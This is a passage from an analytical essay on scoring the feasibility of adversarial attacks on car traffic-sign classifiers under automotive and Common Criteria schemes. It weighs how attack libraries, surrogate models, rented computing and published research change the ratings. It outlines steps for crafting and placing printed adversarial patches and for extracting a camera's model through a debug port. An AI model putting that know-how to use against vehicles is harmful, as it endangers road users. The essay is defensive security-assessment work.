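| Obtain the model | download it | 1 hour | proficient |
| Match its preprocessing | read the documentation and try a few photographs | 1 day | proficient |
| Craft the patch | run the library's patch attack with documented settings | half a day | proficient |
| Print and place it | order a sticker and fix it to a sign | 1 day | layman |
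| Check the effect | photograph the sign from several distances and run the pictures through the model | 2 days | proficient |

The steps take less than a week in total (1 point), and a proficient person can do each of them (3). An ordinary computer and a print shop are enough (0).

Scoring each step separately and adding up the points would be wrong, because four proficient steps would then score 12 for expertise, although one proficient person could do all four. ENISA forbids this in its rules for devices with security boxes, because tools and expertise would count several times over. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) instead uses the highest value from the steps of a path. That suits expertise and equipment, but it could score elapsed time too low. Three steps of five days each take 15 days one after another, which scores 4 points, while the longest of them alone scores 1.

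The hardest remaining step therefore sets the expertise level, however easy the library made the crafting.

Breier and Hou advise rating hardware attacks that are already known by a follower's effort rather than the first attacker's. They argue that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which is long enough for procedures to reach other attackers. They make an exception if evidence shows that every unit needs its own preparation. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car computer while it checks its software. The first attacker's effort scores 27 points and a follower's scores 11. Only the elapsed time score differs, falling from 17 to 1. The follower still needs expert skill and a pulse generator, which scores 4 points for equipment.

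Software differs from the pulse generator because a follower can copy it for nothing. A library can therefore reduce three factors:

| Factor | Typical fall from paper to library | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 points (a month to a week) | an unknown model, trials on the road, long computation |
| Specialist expertise | 3 points (expert to proficient) | a defence that needs an adaptive attack, or another step that takes an expert |
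| Equipment | up to 4 points, if the analyst scored the attacker's own program as equipment | special hardware or very large computers |

The scores for knowledge of the item and window of opportunity should normally stay the same. A library contains no confidential facts about a supplier's classifier, and it doesn't give an attacker any more access to the car.

### A printed patch in four states of public knowledge

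The next example follows the printed patch from before anyone has published a method to when a single command does everything. The points are again assumptions, chosen to show how the scale works.

| What is public | Elapsed time | Expertise | Equipment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 17 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| A paper without code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| A library | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| A one-command tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

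With no published method, an expert needs up to six months to invent the attack and has to write an extensive program. If a paper describes the method, an expert can write the program within a month. The library row matches the path in the first table. The one-command tool is hypothetical, because none of the four libraries can turn a photograph of a sign into a patch that works on the road.

Some evidence supports rating the paper-only state as expert work. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. None of the original teams had released its method as open-source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original researchers about each. Their versions of RP2 and FTE came within 3 percentage points of the published success rates,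 but their version of SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, against 60.5% in the original paper. They suspect the gap comes from differences in settings and in the photographs used to prepare the attack for real conditions. They don't say how long the work took, so the month in the example remains a guess.

The totals also depend on the target. An open target is one where the supplier uses a published model (knowledge 0) and the attacker needs only brief access to a sign (window 1). For a closed target, the attacker needs confidential information about the model (knowledge 7) and repeated access to a car to test the patch (window 4).

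| What is public | Open target | Closed target |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 28, very low | 38, very low |
| A paper without code | 15, medium | 25, very low |
| A library | 5, high | 15, medium |
| A one-command tool | 1, high | 11, high |

On these figures, the library raises the feasibility of attacking the open target from medium to high, and the closed target from very low to medium. The paper removes 13 points and the library 10, but the paper's effect depends heavily on the elapsed-time scale. If the first attacker needed two months instead of six, the car standard's example values would still give 17 points for elapsed time, while the finer Common Criteria scale would give 7. On the Common Criteria scale, the open target would then start at 18 points (medium) and still be medium at 15 after the paper came out.

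The last row is probably too high for the closed target if somebody publishes a finished patch. A follower who downloads a file that already works on a particular car's camera needs no confidential information or test drives, so only the point for access to the sign would remain. Such a file is close to the smartcard rules' idea of a complete script, and it would help an attacker more than any general-purpose library.

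### Does self-written software count as equipment?

In the first two states, the attacker gets 4 points for equipment because they have to write an extensive program, although the elapsed time and expertise scores arguably already cover that work.

Without those 4 points, the totals change as follows:

| What is public | Open target | Closed target |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 24, low | 34, very low |
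| A paper without code | 11, high | 21, low |
| A library | 5, high | 15, medium |
| A one-command tool | 1, high | 11, high |

Releasing a library after the paper no longer changes the open target's rating, because feasibility was already high when the paper came out. The library still saves the attacker about three weeks and removes the need for an expert. For the closed target, the library now raises the rating by one level instead of two.

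So the library's apparent effect on the open target came entirely from counting the program twice, once as equipment and once as the labour of writing it. ENISA's smartcard rules avoid this by letting evaluators score the program or the labour, but not both.

Both choices give nearly the same score for the paper-only state. Suppose writing the program is the only part that takes an expert, and a proficient person can do everything else in less than a week. Scoring the program as bespoke equipment gives 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 7 for equipment, a sum of 11. Scoring the labour instead gives 4, 6 and 0, a sum of 10. Either way, attack feasibility is high for the open target and low for the closed one. If the analyst scored the program as specialised equipment instead of bespoke, the sum would be 8, and the closed target would rise to medium, with 19 points.

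For attacks on neural networks, it is usually better to score the labour, because the analyst can then see which weeks of work a library removes. Equipment points then cover only things that every attacker has to obtain separately, such as a laser or a special test bench. On this basis, a library justifies a reduction of about 6 points from the score when only a paper is available, 3 each for time and expertise.

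### A model nobody has published

The closed target scores 7 for knowledge on the assumption that the attacker needs the supplier's confidential data. An attacker with a surrogate model may not need that data. In the library state, a patch crafted on a surrogate would score 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for the window, for a total of 8 (high feasibility) instead of 15 (medium). However, the patch may not work on the closed target.

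Wang and colleagues tested this on four 2023 or 2024 cars from popular brands. They used two public object detectors to craft the three sticker attacks, then tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars' sign-recognition systems. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations. The researchers drove each combination three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in sunshine.

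Two combinations hid the sign on every run, and the other 28 never did. In the original papers, the average success rate was 51.6% when the attacks were transferred between academic models. The reported rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work on the cars. RP2, with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, fooled one of the cars, while FTE, with 89.8%, fooled none.

Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs. An attacker with all six stop-sign patches would have succeeded against that car in an afternoon, but the patches would have been useless against the other car that recognises stop signs. The overall success rate of 6.67% therefore describes neither car well, and an analyst shouldn't turn it into an average number of attempts. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an earlier case of a vulnerable system, in which printed signs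 designed without access to the model consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving.

A supplier's security team has the camera unit and can run this test. If a patch from a public surrogate works, the team has to remove the 7 knowledge points. If a thorough attempt fails, the team has some reason to keep them. Breier and Hou would put the burden of proof on the supplier, since they rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a unit of the same type. They also point out that an attacker can buy such a unit on the parts market and study it without a time limit. In the library state, that would leave only 1 point for the window, which covers access to the sign. The closed target's total would then fall from 15 points to 12 even with the knowledge points intact, which would make its feasibility high.

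Many suppliers start with a public model and train it further, so their models will fall between the open and closed targets. For a design adapted from a public one, the Common Criteria handbook recommends a knowledge score between 0 and 3, depending on how much the changes matter.

Avoiding the need for confidential data can lower an attack's score more than using a public attack library does. ud din and Ahmed compare their replay attack on a lane-keeping system with an attack that requires the system's design data. The attack that requires the data also needs an expert and up to a month, and it scores 21 points, while the replay attack scores 8. Of the 13-point difference, 7 points come from knowledge and 3 each from time and expertise.

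### Defences and the road

A defence that can only be beaten by an adaptive attack can cancel most of the reduction in scores that the library brings. If redesigning the attack takes an expert up to a month, the library state scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 0 for equipment. The open target then totals 11 points and keeps its high feasibility rating, while the closed target totals 21 and drops from medium to low.

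The analyst shouldn't add those 6 points just because the classifier has a defence. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou give no credit for a countermeasure until there is evidence of how well it works, and they don't accept a design description as evidence. They mention a chip with an error check that detects a single altered bit, which was ineffective because a laser typically alters several neighbouring bits at once. The same caution makes sense for classifiers because many published defences later failed. A team that wants credit for a defence should first test it with an attack designed to defeat it.

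Physical delivery can also make a library attack harder than its success flag suggests. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested remember a sign after seeing it. When they showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, those cars still treated the sign as present. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work every time the system could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign only has to succeed once.

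Suppose, as a simplification, that the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A patch that hides the sign 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. If the car detects a fake sign only 10% of the time, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of detecting it at least once. Real chances aren't independent, since successive camera images look much alike. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks with memory included, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

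An analyst should therefore rate hiding a sign separately from faking one. For a hiding attack on a car with this kind of memory, a week is probably too short, and every extra trial on the road uses up some of the attacker's access. Common Criteria scoring has no factor for luck, but evaluators can cite an attack's reliance on unlikely events as a reason to depart from the calculated rating.

There may also be a much easier way to cause the same harm. Anyone who can put a sticker on a stop sign can put a bag over it, which takes a layman a few minutes and scores 1 point. Breier and Hou say that one path *dominates* another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The bag dominates the hiding patch in all four states of public knowledge, unless the patch does something the bag can't, such as going unnoticed by people who would report a covered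 sign. A patch that makes the car read a higher speed limit has a different effect, so it needs its own rating.

### Computing power

A library doesn't reduce the computation an attack needs, so any equipment points for computing power should remain. Many attacks get no such points because an ordinary gaming computer is enough, as it was for the backdoor attack in *RMF*.

Larger computers are harder to classify. The guide values in ENISA's smartcard rules depend on purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. These values come from a February 2025 draft, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* page now lists a final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable version.

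Purchase price is a poor guide to the equipment rating when attackers can rent processors. Suppose an attack needs a server that costs €250,000 to buy but €500 to rent for a weekend. Its purchase price makes it bespoke equipment, which scores 7 points on the car standard's scale. Yet anyone with a payment card can use it within minutes, which fits the definition of standard equipment much better. Under ENISA's rules, cloud and online services count as equipment, and evaluators may reconsider a bespoke rating if the equipment can be rented.

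Computing power can also replace time. An attack that takes 40 days on one graphics card scores 17 points for elapsed time on the car standard's scale. Ten rented cards could finish in four days if the work divides evenly, reducing the time score to 1. Even if the analyst rates the ten cards as specialised equipment (4), the combined score for time and equipment falls from 17 to 5. Under the Common Criteria handbook, evaluators should use the less expensive combination when one factor can substitute for another, so the analyst should use the 5.

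The handbook gives "hundreds of PCs linked across the Internet" as an example of specialised equipment for very large computations. A cluster that an attacker can rent without special permission probably belongs no higher than this level. If a provider has to approve the customer or the use, a higher level is easier to defend, because the definition of bespoke equipment includes controlled distribution.

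### Is "proficient" the right level?

One could object that the library row's 3 points for expertise are too low, because someone still has to choose which road conditions to simulate. The differences between the original and rebuilt sticker attacks suggest that these choices matter even for researchers.

The smartcard definition of a proficient person as someone who can follow a manual gives a reasonable test. If the library's documented settings produce a working patch, the proficient level is right. If they fail and someone succeeds only by redesigning the attack for the camera, the first attacker needs expert skill. Later attackers may not need that skill if the successful settings become public.

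In the example, the choice doesn't change either rating. With an expert, the open target in the library state would have 8 points instead of 5 and still be rated high, and the closed target would have 18 instead of 15 and still be rated medium.

The opposite objection is that a layman can now do the work with a coding agent. The agent would then count as equipment. An agent that anyone can subscribe to is standard equipment and adds no points, while one whose developer restricts access would be closer to bespoke. Lowering expertise to layman in the library state brings the open target to 2 points, and its feasibility rating stays high. The closed target drops from 15 points to 12, which raises its rating from medium to high.

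The layman level is also hardest to justify in that case. Someone has to get confidential information about the classifier, perhaps by extracting the model from a camera unit, and that may take an expert even if an agent handles the patch. Because the hardest step sets the level, the closed target would then score 18 points with a library. With a one-command tool it would score 17, making its feasibility rating medium instead of high.

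For an open, undefended target, an analyst can reasonably assume that the attacker is a layman using an agent, and this assumption doesn't change the rating. Before assuming the same for a closed target, the analyst should check whether someone without machine-learning training can complete the remaining steps with an available agent.

### What to write down

The Common Criteria handbook expects evaluators to document their estimates and the reasons for them. For an attack that runs from public code, a bare total would soon be impossible to check, because both the code and the target change. A useful record for the printed patch might look like this:

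| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | ART 1.20.1, patch attack, default settings except the patch size |
| Date of the rating | 7 October 2026 |
| Target | camera unit, with the exact software version |
| Steps tested | crafted on a public detector; printed; tried on the camera unit on a bench |
| Steps estimated | effect on a moving car; time a follower would need |
| Assumptions | the attacker has no confidential data; proficient skill; one consumer graphics card |
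| Software effort | scored as time and expertise, not as equipment |

The entry for the tool should identify the exact code, since "available" can mean different things. Yamaguchi and Aoki described RP2 in 2023 as available in experimental form on GitHub, but a year later Wang and colleagues listed it among the attacks without open-source code. The two groups may have meant different versions of the method. Wang and colleagues also said they would release their own code, which would put their rebuilt attacks somewhere between the paper-only and library states.

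The team should record the results of each step it tested as well as the step's name. An entry such as "Tried on the camera unit" should include the number of patches, the number of runs and the surrogate model used, so that a later reader can tell a serious attempt from a brief one. If the team tested only the crafting step, the scores for the rest of the attack path are still estimates.

The date matters because a new publication can make the rating obsolete. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components, or when the design or the expected attackers change. For a classifier, the decision should also be reopened when a new library release adds a relevant attack, someone publishes a similar model, or the supplier retrains its own model.

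## Does public attack code lead to more attacks?

A manufacturer could object to lowering any of these scores. If it knows of no attacker who has used ART against a car, it might argue that the library shouldn't make its cars look riskier.

The objection is about how likely anyone is to try the attack, but the scores measure only the effort it requires. A library reduces that effort as soon as it comes out, even if only researchers download it.

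### Where likelihood enters a risk assessment

The car standard's risk value doesn't depend on how many people want to attack the car. Evidence about attackers' habits is useful later, when the manufacturer decides what to do about each risk. If two scenarios have a risk value of 5 and criminals are already carrying out one of them, it makes sense to deal with that one first.

Other methods include likelihood in the calculation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, multiply the probability of an attack by its cost. They use the result to decide whether a company should switch to a robust model, which is harder to fool but usually makes more ordinary mistakes. In the simplest case, every error costs the same and the robust model costs nothing extra to train. Switching then pays off only if:

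loss of accuracy < normal accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it has to be at least 94.99% accurate. The attack takes the same effort in both cases, but the company should give up much less accuracy to stop it when it is rarer.

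Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, treat feasibility and the attacker's goals as among the factors that determine an attack's likelihood. They consider the likelihood of an attack on traffic signs hard to estimate because nobody has good data on who would want to carry one out or whether it would be worthwhile.

An analyst who lowers the feasibility rating because there are no known attacks is confusing how hard an attack is with whether anyone has tried it. A later reader couldn't tell which of the two a "low" rating reflected. The rating would also have to rise after the first incident, even though the attack had become no easier.

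### Attack libraries in MITRE's records

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published by the American non-profit MITRE (2023). It draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses, so a case study in ATLAS may describe a demonstration rather than a crime.

One entry, technique AML.T0016.000, covers attackers who obtain existing attack code. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* names CleverHans, ART and Foolbox as research libraries that an adversary could weaponise. The definition also includes tools that nobody designed for attacking AI. PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, another website's copy of the entry, links it to three case studies:

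| Case study | Who did it | Main tools or methods recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Camera hijack of a facial recognition system | two fraudsters in China | virtual camera app, software that animates photos |
| VirusTotal poisoning | unknown | metame, a program that rewrites code |
| Organization confusion on Hugging Face | a security researcher | fake company accounts, malware hidden in a model |

None of the summaries mentions CleverHans, ART or Foolbox. The number of outside attackers they record using one of these libraries is zero.

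The camera hijack is the clearest crime of the three. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the fraudsters bought identity data and face photos on an online black market. They turned the photos into videos with blinking eyes and played them to a tax system's face check through the virtual camera app. They then sent fake invoices and collected $77 million. The fraudsters impersonated real people and did not need to compute a gradient, although MITRE calls this an adversarial attack.

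Someone used metame to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Most of the variants didn't run, but several security vendors began to classify them as ransomware, according to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*. Nobody knows who did it, so it could have been an attack or an experiment.

In September 2025, MITRE began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in research, "demonstrated" as effective in a red-team exercise or realistic demonstration, and "realized" as used by a threat actor in a real incident. PromptRiskDB lists AML.T0016.000 as "realized". This does not prove that criminals have used ART, because the technique also covers general-purpose tools and the camera app alone could justify the label.

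The summaries may omit some tools, and the data MITRE (2026) released in May could link more cases to the technique. SecurityBrief reports a newer ATLAS case, a face-swap attack on the identity checks that banks run on new customers. The attack used open-source tools, but a red team carried it out.

Raff and colleagues found much the same when they reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. Only the tax fraud was clearly the work of criminals. The others were mostly academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the affected company.

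### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of an incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

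This sample could have missed the most successful gradient attacks, because a phishing page that the detector rated harmless with high confidence would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

They offer a plausible reason, which is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing inside it, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

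Few practitioners report such attacks either. In a survey reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), 17.3% of participants said they had seen someone or something circumvent their AI systems. Only three people (2.1%) described an evasion attack and two (1.4%) a poisoning attack, and it wasn't always clear that an attack was the cause.

Newer papers add little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that no attacker is known to have used gradients this way, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats attack as a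 serious possibility and models an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one.

The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence that gradient attacks were rare, but weaker evidence that they never happened. If a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, the failure may look like an ordinary error by a poor classifier. Much of the evidence also dates from 2023 or earlier, before coding agents could adapt attack code. Raff and colleagues are sceptical about the present risk for most companies, but they expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if companies strengthen only their ordinary security.

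### What happens when someone publishes a software exploit

Conventional software has much better records. A known flaw usually gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue, so researchers can compare when the flaw became public, when exploit code appeared and when attackers first used it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats published code as a measure of supply and attacks as a measure of use, and describes the two as "only loosely linked". Attackers ignore many flaws that have public code, and many attacks use unpublished code.

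Most flaws never appear in a recorded attack. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) covers 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers are known to have exploited 921 (3.7%). The paper distinguishes flaws with proof-of-concept code from flaws with a ready-to-use exploit in a framework such as Metasploit, a widely used security testing tool. This distinction is similar to the one between research code on GitHub and an attack in ART.

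Even if flaws with a Metasploit module attract more attacks, the module may not be the cause. People tend to write exploits for the flaws that are most worth exploiting, and attackers may choose the same flaws for the same reason.

The most striking comparison has the same problem. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied exploits for sale on a criminal market. Attackers had used 93% of the critical flaws in the sample and 62% of the others, roughly 25 and 17 times the 3.7% in the EPSS data. The two studies cover different flaws, and sellers offer what they expect criminals to buy. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a packaged exploit with paying customers is a much stronger sign of attacks than a published flaw.

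*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises three studies of timing:

- Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them (about 4%). The median time until someone published the code was 2 days, but the mean was 91, because some code appeared very late.
- Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers exploited. The average time to exploitation was five days. Ninety-seven were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a fix was available.
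- Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, using data from 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

The last figure is a maximum from a small sample, and it measures the effect of disclosing a flaw, with or without code. The zero-days also show that many attackers act before anyone publishes an exploit. Together, the studies suggest that publication mainly affects how many people attack and how soon, but they don't isolate how much of the increase comes from the code.

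*Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how published code can bring in new attackers. Skilled hackers typically keep an exploit for a website flaw to themselves while vulnerable sites are easy to find. When such sites become scarce, the hackers sell or publish the exploit. Others add it to popular attack kits, and less skilled people use these against the remaining sites, often causing a second wave of infections. If hackers release code only when the best targets are gone, a simple comparison of attacks before and after the release would understate how much the code helps attackers.

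### Why attacks on models may behave differently

A working exploit can often be used unchanged against many computers running the same vulnerable software, but an attack on a model may need a lot of adjustment, even when its inventors have released their code.

Hamon and Junklewitz tested this with GRAPHITE, a published method for making patches that fool traffic-sign classifiers. They wrote their own version from the paper and the public code. The paper left out some settings, and they had to fix technical problems in the code.

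Their version worked in 75.4% of simulated views, close to the 77.5% they list for the original. When they prepared the patches with a different set of simulated changes, the success rate fell to 55%. In a separate simulation, combining several changes, such as rotation, brightness and perspective, reduced the success rate from 70% to as little as 7%. With printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory, a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked.

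The two researchers had expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, but they couldn't find a reliable way to make robust physical patches in the time available. They conclude that this difficulty should lower the threat assessment for such attacks. They also expect standard libraries such as ART to make attacks more accessible to people outside machine learning. Their experience supports keeping the points for expertise and time when rating a physical attack, but it doesn't justify ignoring a library that removes some of the work.

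Attackers of software and of classifiers also have different incentives. Software flaws usually get patched, so attackers have to hurry before people install the patch, but no patch removes a classifier's general weakness to PGD. Exploiting a computer can also bring in money directly, whereas it is harder to see who profits from a misread stop sign. The software studies are therefore a better guide to attacks on spam filters and online identity checks than to attacks on road signs, because criminals have a financial motive to attack these systems and can often try repeatedly.

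Most weaknesses in models also have no equivalent of CVE's dates. A sign classifier's weakness to PGD, for example, has no publication date of its own, and usually nobody is watching for its first use. Even if the release of a new attack library did lead to more attacks, researchers would have trouble measuring the increase.

### What developers gain

Developers can use the same libraries to attack their own models before anyone else does. Unlike most outsiders, they already have the parameters that white-box attacks such as PGD require. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) calls for more security tools of this kind, so that developers can test and debug models before deployment as they would other software. MITRE has released Arsenal, a plugin that adds attacks on AI to CALDERA, its tool for imitating real attackers in security exercises.

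A test reduces the risk only if the developer can act on the result. Making a model robust can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, according to Raff and colleagues. They also cite a sample of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to the work. Less demanding measures outside the model are often enough, such as auditing its predictions, restricting how people can use them, or adding digital signatures to training data so that tampering is easier to detect.

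A public attack library helps attackers sooner than it helps developers. An attacker can use a new release the same day, while a car maker has to test the classifier, change it and update the cars already on the road. Until then, the analyst should rate the attack against the classifier those cars still run.

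## Do schemes built for hand-crafted exploits capture scripted attacks?

Publishing an attack can raise its feasibility rating from very low to high, even if the product hasn't changed. Breier and Hou show this for hardware attacks on car computers. Such attacks can take specialists weeks or months to develop, but far less time to repeat. Breier and Hou don't discuss attacks on classifiers, so applying their results to an attack library requires further argument.

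### The same chip before and after publication

Breier and Hou scored four hardware attacks on car computers without specific protection. The first attacker and any follower who owns the car or has bought a spare unit have unlimited access. A workshop has the car for hours or days. A stranger would have to remove the computer from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed.

| Attack | First attacker | Follower, own or spare unit | Follower, workshop | Follower, stranger |
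|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Get past an access check by disturbing the supply voltage | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Work out a key from the chip's power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Get past a start-up or update check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

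(A debug port is a connection that engineers use to read and control a chip during development.)

Publishing the electromagnetic attack lowers its score from 27 points to 11, although the chip is no weaker. The same attack can also be rated medium or low, depending on who repeats it. If the impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4. The result therefore depends mostly on what is public and who has access, and very little on how well the chip resists the attack.

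Breier and Hou estimated the scores themselves from published attacks, and they accept that other analysts might choose different levels. The total of 27 points depends heavily on the assumption that the first attacker needs more than a month. If a month were enough, the total would be 14, and publication would raise the rating only from medium to high.

The voltage attack is an example of this smaller change. The follower scores 3 points lower on time and 3 points lower on expertise, the same reduction as when the method for a printed patch moves from a paper into a software library.

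### Four rules and how well they fit a classifier

Breier and Hou propose four rules for rating a hardware attack:

- *Follower:* rate the effort of repeating a known attack, unless evidence shows that every unit needs its own preparation.
- *Profile:* score the window of opportunity for whoever has the widest access, among the attackers who could cause the damage.
- *No credit:* assume that the product has no special resistance until there is evidence that it does. If nobody has published an attack, use the follower's scores from the table as a default.
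- *Evidence:* once there is evidence, choose the levels it supports and cite it in the rating.

The follower rule carries over to classifiers most easily. Someone repeating the electromagnetic attack still has to buy a pulse generator, whereas an attack library is free. The exception for separate preparation should rarely apply, because cars with the same software version normally have the same classifier.

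A published attack on a chip family gives a follower a procedure for that kind of chip, which is much more than a general library provides. The first person to attack a car's camera with ART is a follower for the crafting step but a first attacker for the rest. The analyst should therefore use a follower's scores for the whole path only when someone has published a finished attack on that camera.

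The profile rule works if the analyst considers what each attacker has to do. An attacker can craft a patch on a spare camera unit without a time limit, then needs only brief access to a public sign. Feeding altered images into a stranger's car requires access to that car. An owner who feeds them into their own car has unlimited access, and the attack still belongs in the assessment if it endangers others. Breier and Hou give the example of an owner who defeats a speed limiter.

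The no-credit rule is harder to apply because its default scores come from attacks on chips. An analyst would need similar reference values for attacks on models, but papers seldom report how many weeks an attack took to develop.

The rule could also be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues' stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, but a default that assumes no resistance would treat the car that was fooled the same as the cars that weren't. Breier and Hou acknowledge a similar gap in their own check. They applied their method to ten published attacks, all successful, so they could find attacks it would miss but not products it would flag unnecessarily.

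The evidence rule can change a rating as much as publication does. In one of their examples, a supplier's summary of tests on a security chip supports a score of 27 points and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the same chip gets 8 points and a risk value of 5. They accept such a summary as *documented* evidence. For the most serious cases, they require *demonstrated* evidence, meaning test results that the analyst's team can review, for hardware and software like those in production.

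For a sign classifier, demonstrated evidence would be a test on the camera unit running its release software. The result could go out of date sooner than that of a chip test, because the supplier may retrain the classifier and send it out as an update. The tester also has to show that the attack was working properly, since many published defences looked strong only because they were tested with faulty attacks.

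Hardware attacks can also help an attacker obtain the classifier. Breier and Hou cite research that recovered the parameters of machine-learning models by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions or deliberately causing faults. Suppose a library attack on a secret classifier scores 15 points, including 7 for confidential knowledge and 4 for repeated access to a car. If the attacker can read the model out of a spare camera through an open debug port, the 7 points drop to 0 and the 4 to 1, for a new total of 5. This assumes that the attacker can make sense of the extracted files, which may take an expert. The team should check that the port is closed before counting a model's secrecy as an obstacle.

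### What the point scheme leaves out

Two of the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 do not score the skill or time an attack requires, which a toolkit can reduce. One uses only the attack vector (the attacker's position), and the other multiplies the CVSS exploitability scores for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction.

The attack-potential method scores skill and time, but it combines the effort of developing an attack with the effort of repeating it in a single total. A reader who sees 11 points can't tell whether a newcomer could develop the attack that easily or only copy it.

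A single total is defensible because a car maker needs one rating per attack path to make a decision, and once an attack is public, the follower's effort is the relevant one. Even the smartcard rules, which score the two phases separately, add them into one total. Noting whose effort the total describes would solve most of the problem.

The time scale causes larger errors because it jumps 13 points after one month. A library that shortens an attack from 32 days to 30 removes those 13 points, while one that shortens it from 30 days to 8 removes none. A step that large is hard to defend as a measure of effort, but the values are only examples, and a company may choose its own.

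Published versions of the scale also differ. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting give 4 points for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*. They cite the same standard as Breier and Hou, but label their table I.7 instead of placing it in Annex G, so the values may come from a draft. On that scale, publication would lower the electromagnetic attack's total from 14 points to 10 and raise its feasibility rating from medium to high. Companies should check that they use the same values before they compare totals.

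The high band, which merges the two lowest Common Criteria bands, also covers attacks that take very different amounts of effort. A follower's electromagnetic attack (11 points) gets the same rating as reading an open debug port (3 points), although the first requires an expert with a pulse generator and the second requires a proficient person with standard tools.

The division between the merged bands does matter in product certification. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro explain how the EU scheme works in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*. At the lower of its two assurance levels, a product must resist only attackers with basic attack potential, which covers attacks of up to 9 points. Evaluators accept a weakness that takes more effort to exploit and call it *residual*. If a toolkit lowers an attack from 12 points to 5, the weakness is no longer residual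 and puts the certificate at risk.

However, coarse bands suit uncertain inputs. Misjudging expertise by one level usually changes the total by 3 points, and the upper of the two merged bands is only 4 points wide. Splitting the high band would therefore often give the same attack different ratings depending on the analyst. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to choose different levels and say that counting points can't remove that uncertainty.

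Splitting the high band might not change many decisions either. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on risk values of 3 and above. For a severe impact, the example matrix already gives 3 at low feasibility, so whether a company acts depends on the boundary between 24 and 25 points. A split would mainly help it decide which risk to deal with first.

The method also has no factor for using one tool against many targets. Someone who has learned to use ART against one classifier needs less preparation to attack the next. A patch that works on one camera unit may also work on every car with the same camera and software.

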